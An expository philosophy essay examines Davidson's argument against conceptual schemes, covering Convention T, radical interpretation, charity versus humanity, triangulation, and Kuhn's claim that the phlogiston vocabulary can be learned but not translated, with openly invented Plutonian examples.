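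The example has a different weakness. If we could translate all of Saturnian, and the Saturnian could translate all of Plutonian, we could put Plutonian into English by translating her translations. The series can end in a language we cannot translate only if the translators leave things out or render them only roughly. The Saturnian must then translate Plutonian sentences into the part of her language that we cannot put into English. So the objection works only if translation can fail in part, and Davidson discusses partial failure separately.

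### Organising or fitting something outside all schemes

If translatability is not the test of a language, believers in alternative schemes need another test. They might appeal to Feyerabend's view that old words acquire new meanings when scientists replace a theory. Davidson imagines himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions and thoughts. If a man adopts the new vocabulary, then for all the minister knows, his physiological phrases play the same role that "angry" and "afraid" used to play. Keeping the old words would not show that he had kept the old concepts either.

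So relativists need something besides words to compare. According to Davidson, they rely on scheme-content dualism, the idea that a scheme stands in some relation to something neutral that lies outside all schemes. He called this the third dogma of empiricism because Quine had attacked two others. One was that some sentences are true by their meaning alone, and the other was that each sentence has its own empirical content. The third dogma would provide a test that doesn't depend on translation, since an activity could count as a language if it stood in the right relation to the neutral thing. Davidson sorted the various formulations by whether the scheme organises or fits the neutral thing, and by whether that thing is experience or the world.

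| | The world | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A language organises it | We can organise only what has parts. If two languages organise the same parts, they share many concepts. | Experience has parts too, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, but we pick these out by familiar principles. And a language must also deal with knives and forks. |
| A language fits it | To say that sentences fit the facts is only to say that they are true. | To say that sentences fit all possible sensory evidence is, again, only to say that they are true. |

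Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so someone told to organise the closet itself but leave the shoes and shirts alone would be bewildered. In the same way, a language can organise the world only if the world contains things to sort. Another language might sort those things differently and have words that match none of ours. But we could identify the mismatch only if both languages picked out the same things, and then we could translate much of the other language.

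*Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg 2012) states the difficulty as a contradiction. The content must already be organised, because there must be parts for the language to organise, but it must also be unorganised, because the language is supposed to organise it.

A defender of schemes might reply that a language divides the world as a baker cuts dough, which contains no separate biscuits beforehand, rather than as someone arranges the separate things in a closet. But we understand the baker's work because we can see the dough and describe, in a single language, what two different bakers have done with it. If we cannot say where an alien language divides the world, it is unclear what we mean by claiming that it does.

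Goldberg reports a simpler objection, that scheme and content may be related in ways other than organising and fitting. The objection is fair, because failing to imagine a third relation does not prove that there is none. But until somebody describes one, believers in alien schemes have no test to offer.

Wang accepts that raw, unconceptualised experience is a hopeless idea, but thinks that a scheme's content could be ordinary experience of trees, rivers and other people. This might well allow for some differences between schemes. But it cannot allow for a total difference, because two peoples who both experience trees and rivers already share something that an interpreter could start from.

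### From fitting the evidence to being true

Words can organise experience, but only whole sentences can fit evidence, because only sentences make predictions. A theory can fit all the evidence scientists have and still be false, so Davidson considers all possible sensory evidence, past, present and future. He holds that a theory which fits all of that is true, so saying that it fits the evidence adds nothing to saying that it is true. For "My skin is warm" to be true, my skin has to be warm, and we don't need to mention an extra object called "experience" or "the facts" for the sentence to match.

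Thompson (1991) remarks in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?* that Davidson may be begging the question here against metaphysical realists, who think the world is as it is independently of any evidence we could have. A realist can say that a theory might fit every possible observation and still be false. People who had lived their whole lives in a perfect simulation could have such a theory.

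Realists who take this view can say that a language is a scheme if it is largely true of the world. They then reach the seventh step, a language that is largely true but untranslatable, without appealing to evidence. A relativist who is content with evidence could instead say that an alien scheme fits all possible evidence, without claiming that it is true. This would avoid the argument about truth and translation. But it would be hard to show that an alien sentence fitted the evidence without knowing what observations would count for or against it. If we knew that about many sentences, we would have a good start on translation, roughly like Quine's linguist when he has learned when people assent to "Gavagai" but cannot yet translate the word.

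Wang denies that a scheme can be true or false, because only the assertions people make with it can be. He also thinks that much of what people say within an alien scheme would strike us as neither true nor false. A traditional Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in a person's spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western physician would not call this false. She would wonder why anyone would say it, and the question of its truth would not arise for her. So we should not expect an alien scheme to be largely true by our standards.

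Many Western physicians would probably say that the sentence is false. Even if Wang is right about them, the example is too mild to illustrate a total failure of translation, since we can translate "person", "spleen", "painful" and "causes", and only "yin" is hard to translate. If none of an alien community's utterances seemed to us to be true or false, we would need some other reason to think they were making assertions.

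### Tarski's Convention T

Davidson now has to show that nobody can make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable. He relies on a condition that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth, known as Convention T. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language L must imply, for every sentence of L, a statement of this form:

*s* is true in L if and only if *p*

Here *s* is a name or description of the sentence. If L is English, we replace *p* with the sentence itself, and if L is another language, we replace *p* with a translation of the sentence into English. So a theory of truth for English must imply:

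"Snow is white" is true in English if and only if snow is white.

The statement looks empty, but its two halves do different jobs. The first half mentions an English sentence, and the second half uses that sentence to talk about snow. All the statements of this kind about English, taken together, determine which English sentences are true. Goldberg gives a Spanish example:

"La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white.

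He contrasts it with a statement that fails Tarski's condition:

"La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if grass is green.

This last statement is true, because snow is white and grass is green, and "if and only if" requires only that the two halves have the same truth value. We still reject it as part of a theory of truth because "grass is green" does not translate the Spanish sentence. Tarski therefore needs the notion of translation to pick out the statements that belong in the theory.

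If L is an alien language that we cannot translate, we have nothing to put in place of *p*, so we cannot write down even one of the statements that a theory of truth for L must imply. Davidson says that Convention T expresses our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. He infers that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. If he is right, nobody who calls an alien language "largely true but untranslatable" can explain what "largely true" means.

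### Does Convention T show anything about truth in general?

In *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, Alex Byrne discusses an objection by the philosopher Scott Soames. Convention T requires translation into the language in which the theory is written, which need not be English. A Plutonian logician could write a theory of truth for Plutonian in Plutonian, with a few technical terms added, and satisfy Convention T even if no one on Earth understood it. So the convention gives us no reason to think that a true sentence must have an English translation.

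Byrne adds that if we could make sense of a sentence's being true only when we could translate it into English, not even one true sentence could be untranslatable. A line or two would then be enough to prove that partial failure of translation is impossible too. But Davidson spends the last part of his address on a quite different argument against partial failure.

Ordinary uses of "true" also count against the inference. We can say that physicists in the twenty-fifth century will probably accept some true sentences that nobody can translate into present-day English. Rescher makes much the same claim about our own future science. The claim may be wrong, but it seems meaningful, and we understand it without being able to write down the sentences in question. We seem to be using the general idea that a sentence in any language is true if things are as it says they are.

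Davidson could reply that we understand the remark because we expect English to grow until it can express those sentences. This is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion to the claim that we cannot make sense of a language that no extension of English could ever translate. We could still make sense of a language that we could learn but not translate into English as it stands. Kuhn described Aristotle's Greek as such a language, and Rescher's argument made the same plausible for alien science.

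There is also a tension within Davidson's own philosophy. Goldberg explains that Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, while Davidson took truth for granted and used it to explain interpretation. An interpreter of an unknown language starts from the sentences speakers hold true. Later in the same address, Davidson writes that we can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what he means by it or what belief it expresses. So he allows us some grasp of truth before we have translated anything.

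His best reply is that the interpreter's first judgements are provisional. She assumes that the speakers hold certain sentences true, and the assumption gains support when it helps her work out what they mean. If she never makes progress, she has less and less reason to think that they were holding anything true. That is plausible, but it concerns the interpreter's evidence, whereas the original claim was that we cannot even understand what it would be for an untranslatable language to contain truths.

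A theory can also state correctly when the sentences of a language are true and still fail to translate them. A review of *The Structure of Truth*, the lectures Davidson gave at Oxford in 1970, describes an example by John Foster, a theory on which "is white" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is white and the earth moves. Since the earth does move, everything that follows from the theory is true. It implies that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white and the earth moves, which is correct but does not give the sentence's meaning. Davidson accepted that Foster had refuted his own earlier conjecture that a suitable set of true statements of this kind would determine what every sentence means.

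This only slightly helps the case for a wholly untranslatable language. To construct a theory like Foster's for Plutonian, we would have to know which Plutonian predicates apply to which things, and we would hardly call a language wholly untranslatable if we knew that much about it.

### Does the longer argument avoid verificationism?

The short argument seems to rely on something like verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has no meaning if nobody could check whether it was true. It starts from the premise that there could be no evidence of an uninterpretable language, and it concludes that no such language exists. Few philosophers now accept verificationism, so an argument that relies on it will persuade few of them.

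Critics find the same pattern in the longer argument. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of course notes from Georgetown University, includes the charge that Davidson confuses our having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with the community actually speaking one. According to the notes, this is a covert verificationist premise that would be unlikely to convince Kant. Byrne also observes that Davidson often treats whether translation could fail as the same question as whether we could find out that it had.

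But Byrne suggests a more charitable reading. Perhaps Davidson thinks the only convincing way to show that untranslatable languages are possible is to show that we could have good evidence of one. On this reading, he is answering people who claim to have reasons to believe in such languages, and he doesn't need the principle that whatever we cannot check is meaningless.

Byrne then reconstructs the argument in terms of evidence. In this version, the Saturnians produce strings of symbols in an apparently systematic way, and all our attempts at translation fail. We want to know whether a particular string is meaningful, but we can't ask them because we don't understand anything they say. We might try to find out whether the string is true, because only a meaningful string can be true or false. But according to the argument, the only way to do that is to use a statement of Tarski's form, with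 an English translation in place of *p*, and anyone who could do that would have shown that the string was translatable.

Byrne thinks this is too sketchy to be convincing, because there may be other ways to confirm that the strings are meaningful. Suppose a Saturnian sends a long string to a distant colony, and an engineer there repairs an unfamiliar machine on her first attempt. When the string contains a mistake, she makes a corresponding mistake. This would be excellent evidence that the strings carried instructions, even if we went centuries without being able to translate them.

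Davidson could naturally respond that we would at least know that the string was about repairing that machine. This is a good point, because evidence that sounds are speech usually comes from a connection between the sounds and something else we can observe, which also gives a translator somewhere to begin. So a language that we had good reason to recognise would probably not be completely unintelligible to us. But knowing roughly what a message is about falls far short of being able to translate any significant range of sentences, so total failure, as Davidson defines it, would still be possible.

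A bolder defence limits Davidson's assumption to meaning, so that he can reject verificationism about everything else. A distant planet can exist even if no one could detect it, but meaning cannot be hidden, because speakers have to learn what words mean from one another. Goldberg quotes Davidson's later claim that words have no meaning beyond what an "adequately equipped" person could discover. On this view, if no interpreter could ever work out what certain sounds meant, they would mean nothing.

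Byrne's objection to a similar argument of Quine's also applies here. We learn that there are atoms from observable evidence, but it doesn't follow that the existence of atoms consists in facts about what we observe. Similarly, a child may learn what "rabbit" refers to by watching people speak, even though the word's meaning does not consist in their behaviour.

The phrase "adequately equipped" raises a further problem. A Plutonian child is adequately equipped to learn Plutonian, so the meanings of Plutonian words are public among Plutonians. We can accept everything Davidson says about the public character of meaning and still wonder whether a human could learn those meanings. To rule out a language that its own speakers can learn but we cannot, he needs a reason to think that any interpreter can learn what one interpreter can.

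Davidson's account of interpretation gives him a reason to deny that a wholly untranslatable language makes sense, especially through the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be right about most things. Commentators disagree about whether his argument against total failure of translation depends on this account. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) traces his rejection of schemes partly to the nature of radical interpretation. Hough (2001), in *Davidson's Third Dogma*, reads Davidson's address as arguing that scheme-content dualism is contradictory, without any premises about charity or radical interpretation. Hough's reading fits the order of the text, because Davidson introduces charity only after he claims to have disposed of total failure. But on that reading his argument depends on Convention T, which cannot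 support so strong a conclusion. Goldberg thinks Davidson doesn't need the argument against total failure, because if partial failure is impossible, total failure is impossible too.

One could also defend the conclusion by arguing that all speakers must have certain concepts. Byrne says that if the Saturnians speak a language, they are presumably rational agents with beliefs, desires and the other usual psychological states. We can then ask whether agents this much like us must share some of our concepts, such as those of basic logic or physical objects. Byrne calls this a difficult question, and no fact about the word "true" seems likely to settle it.

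### Why Davidson did not conclude that there is only one scheme

Davidson explicitly rejects the inference that if there cannot be two schemes, everyone must share the same one. He writes that it would be wrong to announce "the glorious news" that all speakers of language share a common scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one. The inference is a natural one, and the Georgetown notes include it in their reconstruction of his argument, which ends with the conclusion that there is only one set of concepts, namely ours.

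Thompson quotes a later explanation in which Davidson advises against saying that there is one scheme, because that would suggest that we knew what it would mean to have several. Thompson agrees, and contrasts this position with that of the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. He argues that Putnam's views commit Putnam to a single scheme that all persons share.

Goldberg objects that we don't need untranslatable languages to give the idea of a shared scheme some content. We can talk about the set of all the ways the world could logically be, he argues, even though there could not be a second such set. We can also contrast languages with noises that are not languages. If all languages translate into one another, he asks, why not call what they have in common a scheme?

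One answer is that the disagreement is partly about the word "scheme". Davidson used it for something that organises or fits a neutral content, so if there is no such content, there are no schemes, not even one. Goldberg could keep the word for whatever all languages have in common, and Davidson would have little reason to object. Davidson thought we could give up schemes and keep both the world and objective truth. In his view, with nothing standing between our beliefs and the world, we are back in direct touch with the familiar objects that make our sentences true or false.

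## What follows if only part of a language resists translation?

The examples that led people to believe in different conceptual schemes all involve partial failure of translation, so even a successful argument against wholly untranslatable languages would not address them. Davidson discussed partial failure in the last few pages of his address and argued that it does not support conceptual relativism either.

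To address partial failures of translation, Davidson turned from Convention T to the question of how anyone comes to understand a stranger's speech. He answered with an account of radical interpretation, which is interpreting a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Ordinarily we use what people mean to find out what they believe, and the other way round. If we know that a Plutonian's word "tavik" means "river", and she points at something and sincerely says "That is a tavik", we can tell that she believes it is a river. If we know that she believes it is a river, we can guess what "tavik" means. An interpreter starting from scratch knows neither what she means nor what she believes. Davidson calls a speaker's acceptance of a sentence "the vector of two forces", because it results from both the sentence's meaning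 and the speaker's beliefs. Similarly, a ship's course results from its engines and the current, and someone who knows only the course cannot work out what either contributed.

So the interpreter has to work out meaning and belief together, from evidence we can gather without knowing either. Davidson proposed using the attitude of holding a sentence true, which we can often recognise before we know what the sentence means. His essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) gives the example of Kurt, a German speaker who holds "Es regnet" true at noon on a Saturday when it is raining near him. Many similar observations, of different speakers at different times, support the hypothesis that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining near the speaker.

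The whole procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Record which sentences the speakers hold true, and what is going on around them at the time.
2. Assume that the speakers are mostly right, and look for conditions that obtain just when they hold each sentence true.
3. Find the words that recur in different sentences and work out what each contributes, so that the theory also covers sentences nobody has uttered yet.
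4. Go back to the cases that do not fit, and decide whether the speaker made a mistake or the theory is wrong.

Step 2 applies the principle of charity, with the interpreter judging what is right by her own standards. Davidson insists that charity "is not an option", because the interpreter could never begin without it. If the speaker might be wrong about anything, the speaker's words might mean anything. Holding the speaker's beliefs roughly fixed lets the interpreter work out what the words mean. Davidson also thinks it makes no sense to worry that charity might lead to massive error, because until the interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with her own, there is nothing for her to be mistaken about.

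Charity allows plenty of disagreement. The interpreter weighs agreement against simplicity, the effects of the speaker's upbringing, and what she knows about the mistakes people make. But two people can disagree about whether whales are fish only if they agree on enough other things to both be talking about whales.

In Davidson's example, you see a ketch sail past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a tall mast and a shorter one behind it, but the shorter mast stands further back on a yawl. Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, in which case he has a false belief and uses the word in the ordinary way. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably has a true belief about the boat and uses the word "yawl" differently from you. His remark fits both descriptions. We settle such cases all the time without noticing,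 by choosing the description that gives the speaker the more reasonable beliefs.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an interpreter on Pluto already knows how people there say yes and no, and wants to translate "tavik". She records 100 cases in which someone either applied the word to something or refused to.

| What the speaker was looking at | Uses | What the speaker said | True if "tavik" means "water"? | True if "tavik" means "river"? |
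|---|---|---|---|---|
| A river in plain view | 55 | "tavik" | yes | yes |
| A canal | 5 | "tavik" | yes | no |
| A lake or pond | 35 | "not tavik" | no | yes |
| A river in thick fog | 5 | "not tavik" | no | no |
| **Uses that come out true** | 100 | | **60** | **90** |

Charity favours "river", which makes 90 uses true, over "water", which makes only 60 true. This result depends on counting the speakers' refusals to apply the word. If the interpreter had logged only the 60 times they applied it, "water" would have fit every case and "river" would have failed for the five canals.

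Ten uses still come out false. Five are easy to explain, because anybody can miss a river in fog. The other five, which involve canals, pose the same choice as the ketch and yawl. Perhaps the Plutonians mistook the canals for rivers, or perhaps "tavik" means "watercourse", which would make 95 uses true. That is some reason to prefer "watercourse", but the mistake would be natural if Plutonian canals are old and overgrown. The interpreter would also have to check how each translation affects every other sentence that contains the word, since charity applies to the whole theory.

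She then turns to "drenn", which speakers apply to certain rivers, songs, tools and people. In another 100 cases, they apply it in 50 and refuse it in the other 50. Translating it as "old", the best English word she can find, makes them right in 58 cases. A word that applied to everything would make them right in 50, so "old" is hardly a translation. If she adopted it anyway, she would have to suppose that the Plutonians were wrong about the age of things 42 times out of 100, although they keep excellent records.

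She could try a longer phrase, such as "old, or blue, or once owned by a cousin". With enough clauses it might fit the whole log, but it would probably fail on the next hundred uses, which is one reason Davidson asks for simplicity. Suppose she gives up on definitions, stays for two years and picks up "drenn" as a child would. She now predicts 96 of the next 100 uses correctly, so she can interpret the word, but she still cannot translate it into English.

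### Different concepts or different beliefs?

Davidson denies that we could ever be compelled to say that the Plutonians have a concept English speakers lack, though it is natural to say so. When other people think differently from us, he writes, no general principle or evidence can force us to locate the difference in our beliefs "rather than in our concepts".

The canals illustrate what he means. If the interpreter translates "tavik" as "river", she reports that the Plutonians share her concept of a river and have a false belief about canals. If she translates it as "watercourse", she reports that they have no such false belief but group things differently. Her log of 100 uses is the same either way. Now suppose the Plutonians reject a sentence she has translated as "Things go on existing when nobody is looking at them". She could revise her translation until the only remaining disagreement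 was about something less basic, though we would be tempted to credit them with a different scheme because we are so attached to this sentence.

Davidson concludes that partial failure of translation, like total failure, does not give conceptual relativism a solid meaning. We could never be in a position to judge that other people had concepts or beliefs "radically different from our own", because we could only interpret them by finding them mostly in agreement with us. He adds that enlarging the area of agreement makes claims of difference clearer.

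Davidson's examples show that no sharp line separates a change of belief from a change of concept. Physicists once assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, and since Einstein they have held that the answer depends on the observer's motion. We could describe this as a new opinion about simultaneity or as a new concept of it, and it hardly matters which. But many distinctions without a sharp line still have clear cases on either side. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia has the concept of a capital city and a false belief. A person from a society without states or cities may lack the concept altogether.

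It is also too much to require that the evidence force a decision, because empirical evidence rarely does. The interpreter could insist that "drenn" means "old" and that careful record-keepers are constantly wrong about dates, but this would be a bad theory, and Davidson's own method gives her reasons to reject it. She can also test her translation of "tavik" by showing a Plutonian how workers dug a canal. If the Plutonian says, "Then it wasn't a tavik after all," that is evidence that the word means "river" and that calling the canal a tavik was a mistake. If the Plutonian shrugs and keeps using the word, that is evidence that it means "watercourse".

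Wang defends a distinction of this modest kind. He concedes that the notion of a scheme would be self-defeating if we could draw no line at all between a scheme and the beliefs people form with it, but he thinks the line can be relative and fuzzy. A community protects some sentences and uses them to explain its words, while it readily gives up others when experience goes against them. He borrows Wittgenstein's comparison of the most settled parts of a world view to a riverbed and the rest to the water. The bed shifts too, but slowly enough for us to tell it from the water.

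Davidson could reply that the canal test relies on everything else the interpreter has translated. It does, and this supports his claim that we can recognise a difference only against a background of agreement. So we can have good evidence of particular differences in concepts, as long as we can translate most of the language.

### Charity or humanity?

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter tries to interpret speakers as being right. Richard Grandy, an American philosopher, argued in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973) that she should try to make them understandable, even if that sometimes means interpreting them as wrong. Under what he called the principle of humanity, she supposes that the connections among a speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings resemble her own as closely as possible.

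Grandy imagines a man called Paul who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. We should interpret Paul as saying something false about the man in front of him, since anybody might mistake water in a martini glass for a martini. Taking him to mean the man in the garden would make his remark true, but he has no way of knowing about that man.

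The principles of charity and humanity are similar, because Davidson had already allowed for explicable error under charity. They differ most when a whole community is wrong for good reasons. Charity makes it hard for an interpreter to conclude that most of the community's beliefs about the heavens are false. Humanity lets her conclude this easily if she would have believed the same things with their instruments and teachers.

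Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, makes a similar proposal about scientific theories. He thinks we should not assume that past theories are mostly true, because in the history of science good but false theories have given way to better ones. The interpreter of an old theory should assume that its author was rational, with beliefs that were coherent, responsive to the available evidence and appropriate to the period. She can assume this without finding English sentences that are true whenever the author's are.

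This weakens Davidson's conclusion that we could never judge other people's beliefs to be radically different from ours, at least for theories. It helps less with very strange minds, because the principle of humanity requires us to work out what we would believe in the speaker's position, which gets harder the less the speaker resembles us, whereas charity requires only that we can tell whether what the speaker accepts is true.

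### Two creatures and a shared object

In later essays, from the 1980s onwards, Davidson asked why we should say that a speaker's word is about the thing we see in front of her, when many other things also help to cause her to utter it. His account of interpretation had passed over this question. A child learns to say "table" in the presence of tables, but the light striking her eyes and the nerves firing in her brain also help to cause her utterance. If we consider the child alone, nothing picks out the table as the cause she is talking about.

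Davidson's solution, which he called triangulation, adds a second creature. A teacher sees the table and also sees the child respond to it. She finds the child's responses similar to one another, and likewise the tables that prompt them. The child in turn responds to the teacher and to the table. Lines drawn from the child and the teacher to what each is responding to meet at the table, not at the child's retina or in the teacher's brain. A third line joins the child and the teacher. The triangle also allows for error, since the child may say "table" where the teacher expects something else, and both can notice the mismatch. Davidson held that this interaction is necessary for thought but not sufficient, because two animals might interact this way without having any thoughts.

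If he is right, any thinker's first thoughts are about things that another creature can also respond to. This would explain why an interpreter always has somewhere to begin, and it gives some support to the principle of charity.

But the teacher can only teach the child words if they both group things in the same way. Suppose that a Plutonian infant learns its words by responding to slight changes in a magnetic field. Its parents detect the same changes, so the infant and its parents form a triangle. A human visitor does not feel the changes, so the infant's cries seem random to her. She might eventually join in with the help of instruments, but she might also never find out which changes the Plutonians treat as similar. Triangulation therefore gives a reason to think that every speaker must be interpretable by some other creature, but it does not show that this creature could be human.

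### Learning without translating

After two years among the Plutonians, the interpreter had learned to use "drenn" but still had no translation for it. Kuhn centred his reply to critics who accused him of contradicting himself on this possibility of learning a word without translating it. Sankey quotes one such critic, Hilary Putnam, who complained that it is "totally incoherent" to tell us that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

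In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn returned to the claim of incommensurability that he and Feyerabend had made twenty years earlier. According to the abstract, historians can and must interpret an old theory in a later language, but they cannot translate it and do not need to. Kuhn's example was phlogiston.

Most eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. They thought a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more of it. They also thought that heating a metal in air drives off its phlogiston and leaves a dull powder, and that roasting the powder with charcoal, which they considered rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. In 1774 Joseph Priestley, an English chemist, collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour. He concluded that it was air with hardly any phlogiston, which could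 therefore absorb a lot, and named it "dephlogisticated air". The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and held that burning bodies combine with it.

If a modern chemist translates Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen", many of his reports come out true, such as his report that a candle burns brightly in it. But his explanation that dephlogisticated air is air deprived of phlogiston then becomes the claim that oxygen is air deprived of phlogiston, which is not what he meant in explaining the name. If she instead writes "air that has lost the substance burning bodies release", she captures his explanation, but no such substance exists, so his reports of successful experiments no longer describe anything real. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested choosing a translation separately for each occurrence of the term. Kuhn replied that this preserves what the words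 refer to but loses the rest of their meaning. A reader would find Priestley switching between unrelated expressions and could not see why he thought he was discussing one thing.

A historian avoids the problem by learning Priestley's vocabulary. She learns "phlogiston" together with related terms such as "calx" (the dull powder) and "principle" (an ingredient that gives bodies their characteristic qualities). She can then read his books without translating them into modern chemistry.

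Sankey explains why a person can, without contradiction, understand a language that cannot be fully translated into their own. Translation requires one language to contain expressions that mean the same as expressions in the other, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Bilingual people understand both of their languages without translating between them, so a person can understand two languages even if one cannot express everything the other can.

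According to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), in the late 1960s and 1970s Kuhn pictured scientists on either side of a revolution as members of different language communities who work to become translators. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, wrote of bilinguals instead, and gave an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette". So for any occasion on which "The cat sat on the mat" is true, there is a French sentence that describes it, but no single French sentence covers all and only those occasions.

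The phlogiston vocabulary is harder to translate than "mat". A French speaker could say "tapis, paillasson ou carpette" and add the remaining words to the list, but each phlogiston term is explained using other terms from the same theory. Even so, the few English sentences above gave a rough idea of the theory. Kuhn would say that such sentences teach the reader a little of Priestley's language, while his opponents would call them a rough translation.

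### Sentences that are neither true nor false for us

Davidson describes a change of scheme as people coming to accept an important range of sentences that they previously took to be false. Rescher objected in "Conceptual Schemes" (1980) that a new scheme changes the subject, as it did between Galen and Pasteur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore wanted a logic with a third value, "indeterminate", for sentences that are true in one scheme but to which people with another scheme cannot assign a truth value.

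Wang develops this into the general account behind his example of the Chinese physician. He argues that philosophers in Quine's tradition assume most sentences of any language are true or false from the interpreter's point of view, however different the two languages are. On his own view, two schemes differ when certain sentences are candidates for truth or falsity for people who use one scheme but not for people who use the other. He cites Kuhn on Aristotle, and the philosopher Ian Hacking on Paracelsus, a Renaissance physician. Hacking found that he could not call much of what Paracelsus wrote false, because he could not attach truth or falsehood to it. Kuhn had reached a similar position by 1990, when he divided the evaluation of a scientific statement into two questions. We first ask whether it is a candidate for truth or falsity, which depends on our vocabulary, and only then whether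 the evidence supports it.

An interpreter who applies charity tries to maximise the number of sentences that come out true, but on this account she cannot score some sentences, because she regards them as neither true nor false. She would have to leave their rows blank in the log for "drenn".

But the account fails to distinguish two reasons why someone might be unable to call a sentence true or false. She may not understand it yet. The interpreter could not have judged "This river is drenn" on the day she arrived, but after two years she can, and a historian who has learned Priestley's vocabulary can say that there is no phlogiston and that Priestley was wrong about why candles go out. Or she may understand the sentence and think that it rests on a false assumption. Many philosophers say this about "The present king of France is bald", since France has no king, and the same analysis fits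 "Phlogiston is lighter than air". But a false assumption is a mistaken belief, and we can usually state it in our own words. So we cannot infer a different scheme merely because a sentence strikes us as neither true nor false.

Wang could answer that even after years of study a modern reader cannot take Paracelsus's sentences seriously as candidates for belief. This is probably true, but it may reflect our confidence that Paracelsus was wrong rather than any lack of understanding.

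### Does a borrowed word count as a translation?

A defender of Davidson can point out that the interpreter is free to use the Plutonian word "drenn" when she speaks English, and to teach it to her colleagues by showing them examples. Once it catches on, "drenn" is an English word that translates the Plutonian one. English borrowed "taboo" from Tongan and "oxygen" from French without becoming a different language. If a language includes whatever its speakers can add to it, then anyone who learns a foreign word can translate it.

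The principle that whatever anyone can think can be said in any natural language leads to the same conclusion. Sankey is willing to accept this principle if languages can grow without limit, since nothing fixes where one language ends and another begins. But he calls this concession "entirely trivial", because it implies only that everything translates into a language that can express everything, not that everything translates into English as it is at a particular time.

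Sankey adds that the special vocabulary of a theory cannot grow in the same way. A theory limits what its users can consistently believe in, so Lavoisier could not add phlogiston to his chemistry and keep his own account of burning. Translation may therefore fail between the vocabularies of two theories even though English contains both. This explains how Kuhn could write about old theories in English without contradicting himself, since he used the rest of the language to describe two parts of it that cannot be translated into each other.

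Kuhn's no-overlap principle, that two kinds cannot share members unless one includes the other, rules out less borrowing than he supposed. An astronomer can define "Ptolemaic planet" as "heavenly body that moves against the background of the fixed stars, including the sun and moon". She can then truly say that the sun is a Ptolemaic planet and the earth is not, without changing her own use of "planet". Unlike Ptolemy, she will not expect Ptolemaic planets to obey a common set of laws. Kuhn would say, correctly, that she has only labelled Ptolemy's kind and is not classifying things as Ptolemy did. She disagrees with Ptolemy about which groupings are useful for astronomy, but she can still state what he believed.

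Davidson eventually restricted his claim. Hernández Iglesias's *Esquemas y rudimentos* ("Schemes and Rudiments", 2004) continues his years-long debate with Davidson. He had objected that learning a first language is a counterexample to the view that every language must translate into one we already know. A child's speech at ten does not translate into her speech at two, and she did not learn most of the new words through definitions in terms of the old. In a 1999 reply, Davidson gave up his argument from Convention T, which he agreed was confused, but he still held that everybody's language translates into everybody else's.

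He defended this by arguing that a two-year-old partly knows a single language, whose words depend on one another for their meaning, rather than speaking a small language that she later exchanges for a bigger one. Similarly, half the parts of a car engine are not a small engine. Hernández Iglesias answers that if the language we translate into is the one the child has yet to learn, the claim is just that English translates into English. The defence also does not cover an adult who already speaks a complete language and then studies physics.

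Davidson also granted that nobody can translate the concepts of physics, biology or law into a rudimentary language. He now claimed only that the rudiments of every language are translatable. These include the means to identify people and other medium-sized, fairly durable objects, to describe how these change in space and time, to talk about causes, and to express generality, identity and negation. He did not regard the list as complete.

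Davidson said that his rejection of conceptual relativism was only ever meant to imply this. Hernández Iglesias points out that the 1974 address also argued against partial failure of translation, which Davidson accepts in the reply. He thinks the rudiments look very much like a conceptual scheme shared by all speakers, which Davidson had refused to recognise in 1974. Davidson called the idea rather Kantian in the reply. The criticism seems fair, but the revised claim is also more believable than the original. Triangulation provides an argument for it, because objects that two creatures can both see and point to are just the sort of thing Davidson put on his list.

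### What remains of the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about the word "translation". Kuhn is right that people can learn what they cannot translate if translating means finding an exact equivalent in present-day English. But if an equivalent in some extension of English also counts, then English speakers can translate whatever they can learn. The two claims are compatible. Kindi (2017) recalls the old Italian saying *traduttore, traditore* ("translator, traitor"), and nobody would conclude from what Shakespeare loses in Italian translation that Italians and the English live in different conceptual worlds.

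Quine fits this approach, since he replied to Davidson in 1981 that by a very alien scheme he meant only a language "awkward or baffling to translate". This was not a retreat, because Davidson had quoted an earlier essay in which Quine wrote that to call a language radically different from ours is only to say that "the translations do not come smoothly". On this view, schemes differ by degree. "Tavik" translates easily and "drenn" very badly, and we can say so without first deciding whether the Plutonians have different concepts or different beliefs. Quine's version makes sense, though few people would find it exciting, and Davidson had remarked that conceptual relativism tends to become less exciting as it becomes clearer.

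Kuhn and Davidson were also closer on substance than their exchanges suggest. Kuhn wrote that the vocabularies of any two communities must overlap in major ways, or nobody could get from one to the other. Davidson's rudiments are a proposal about what that overlap contains. Both would expect an interpreter on Pluto to find many words like "tavik" and a few like "drenn".

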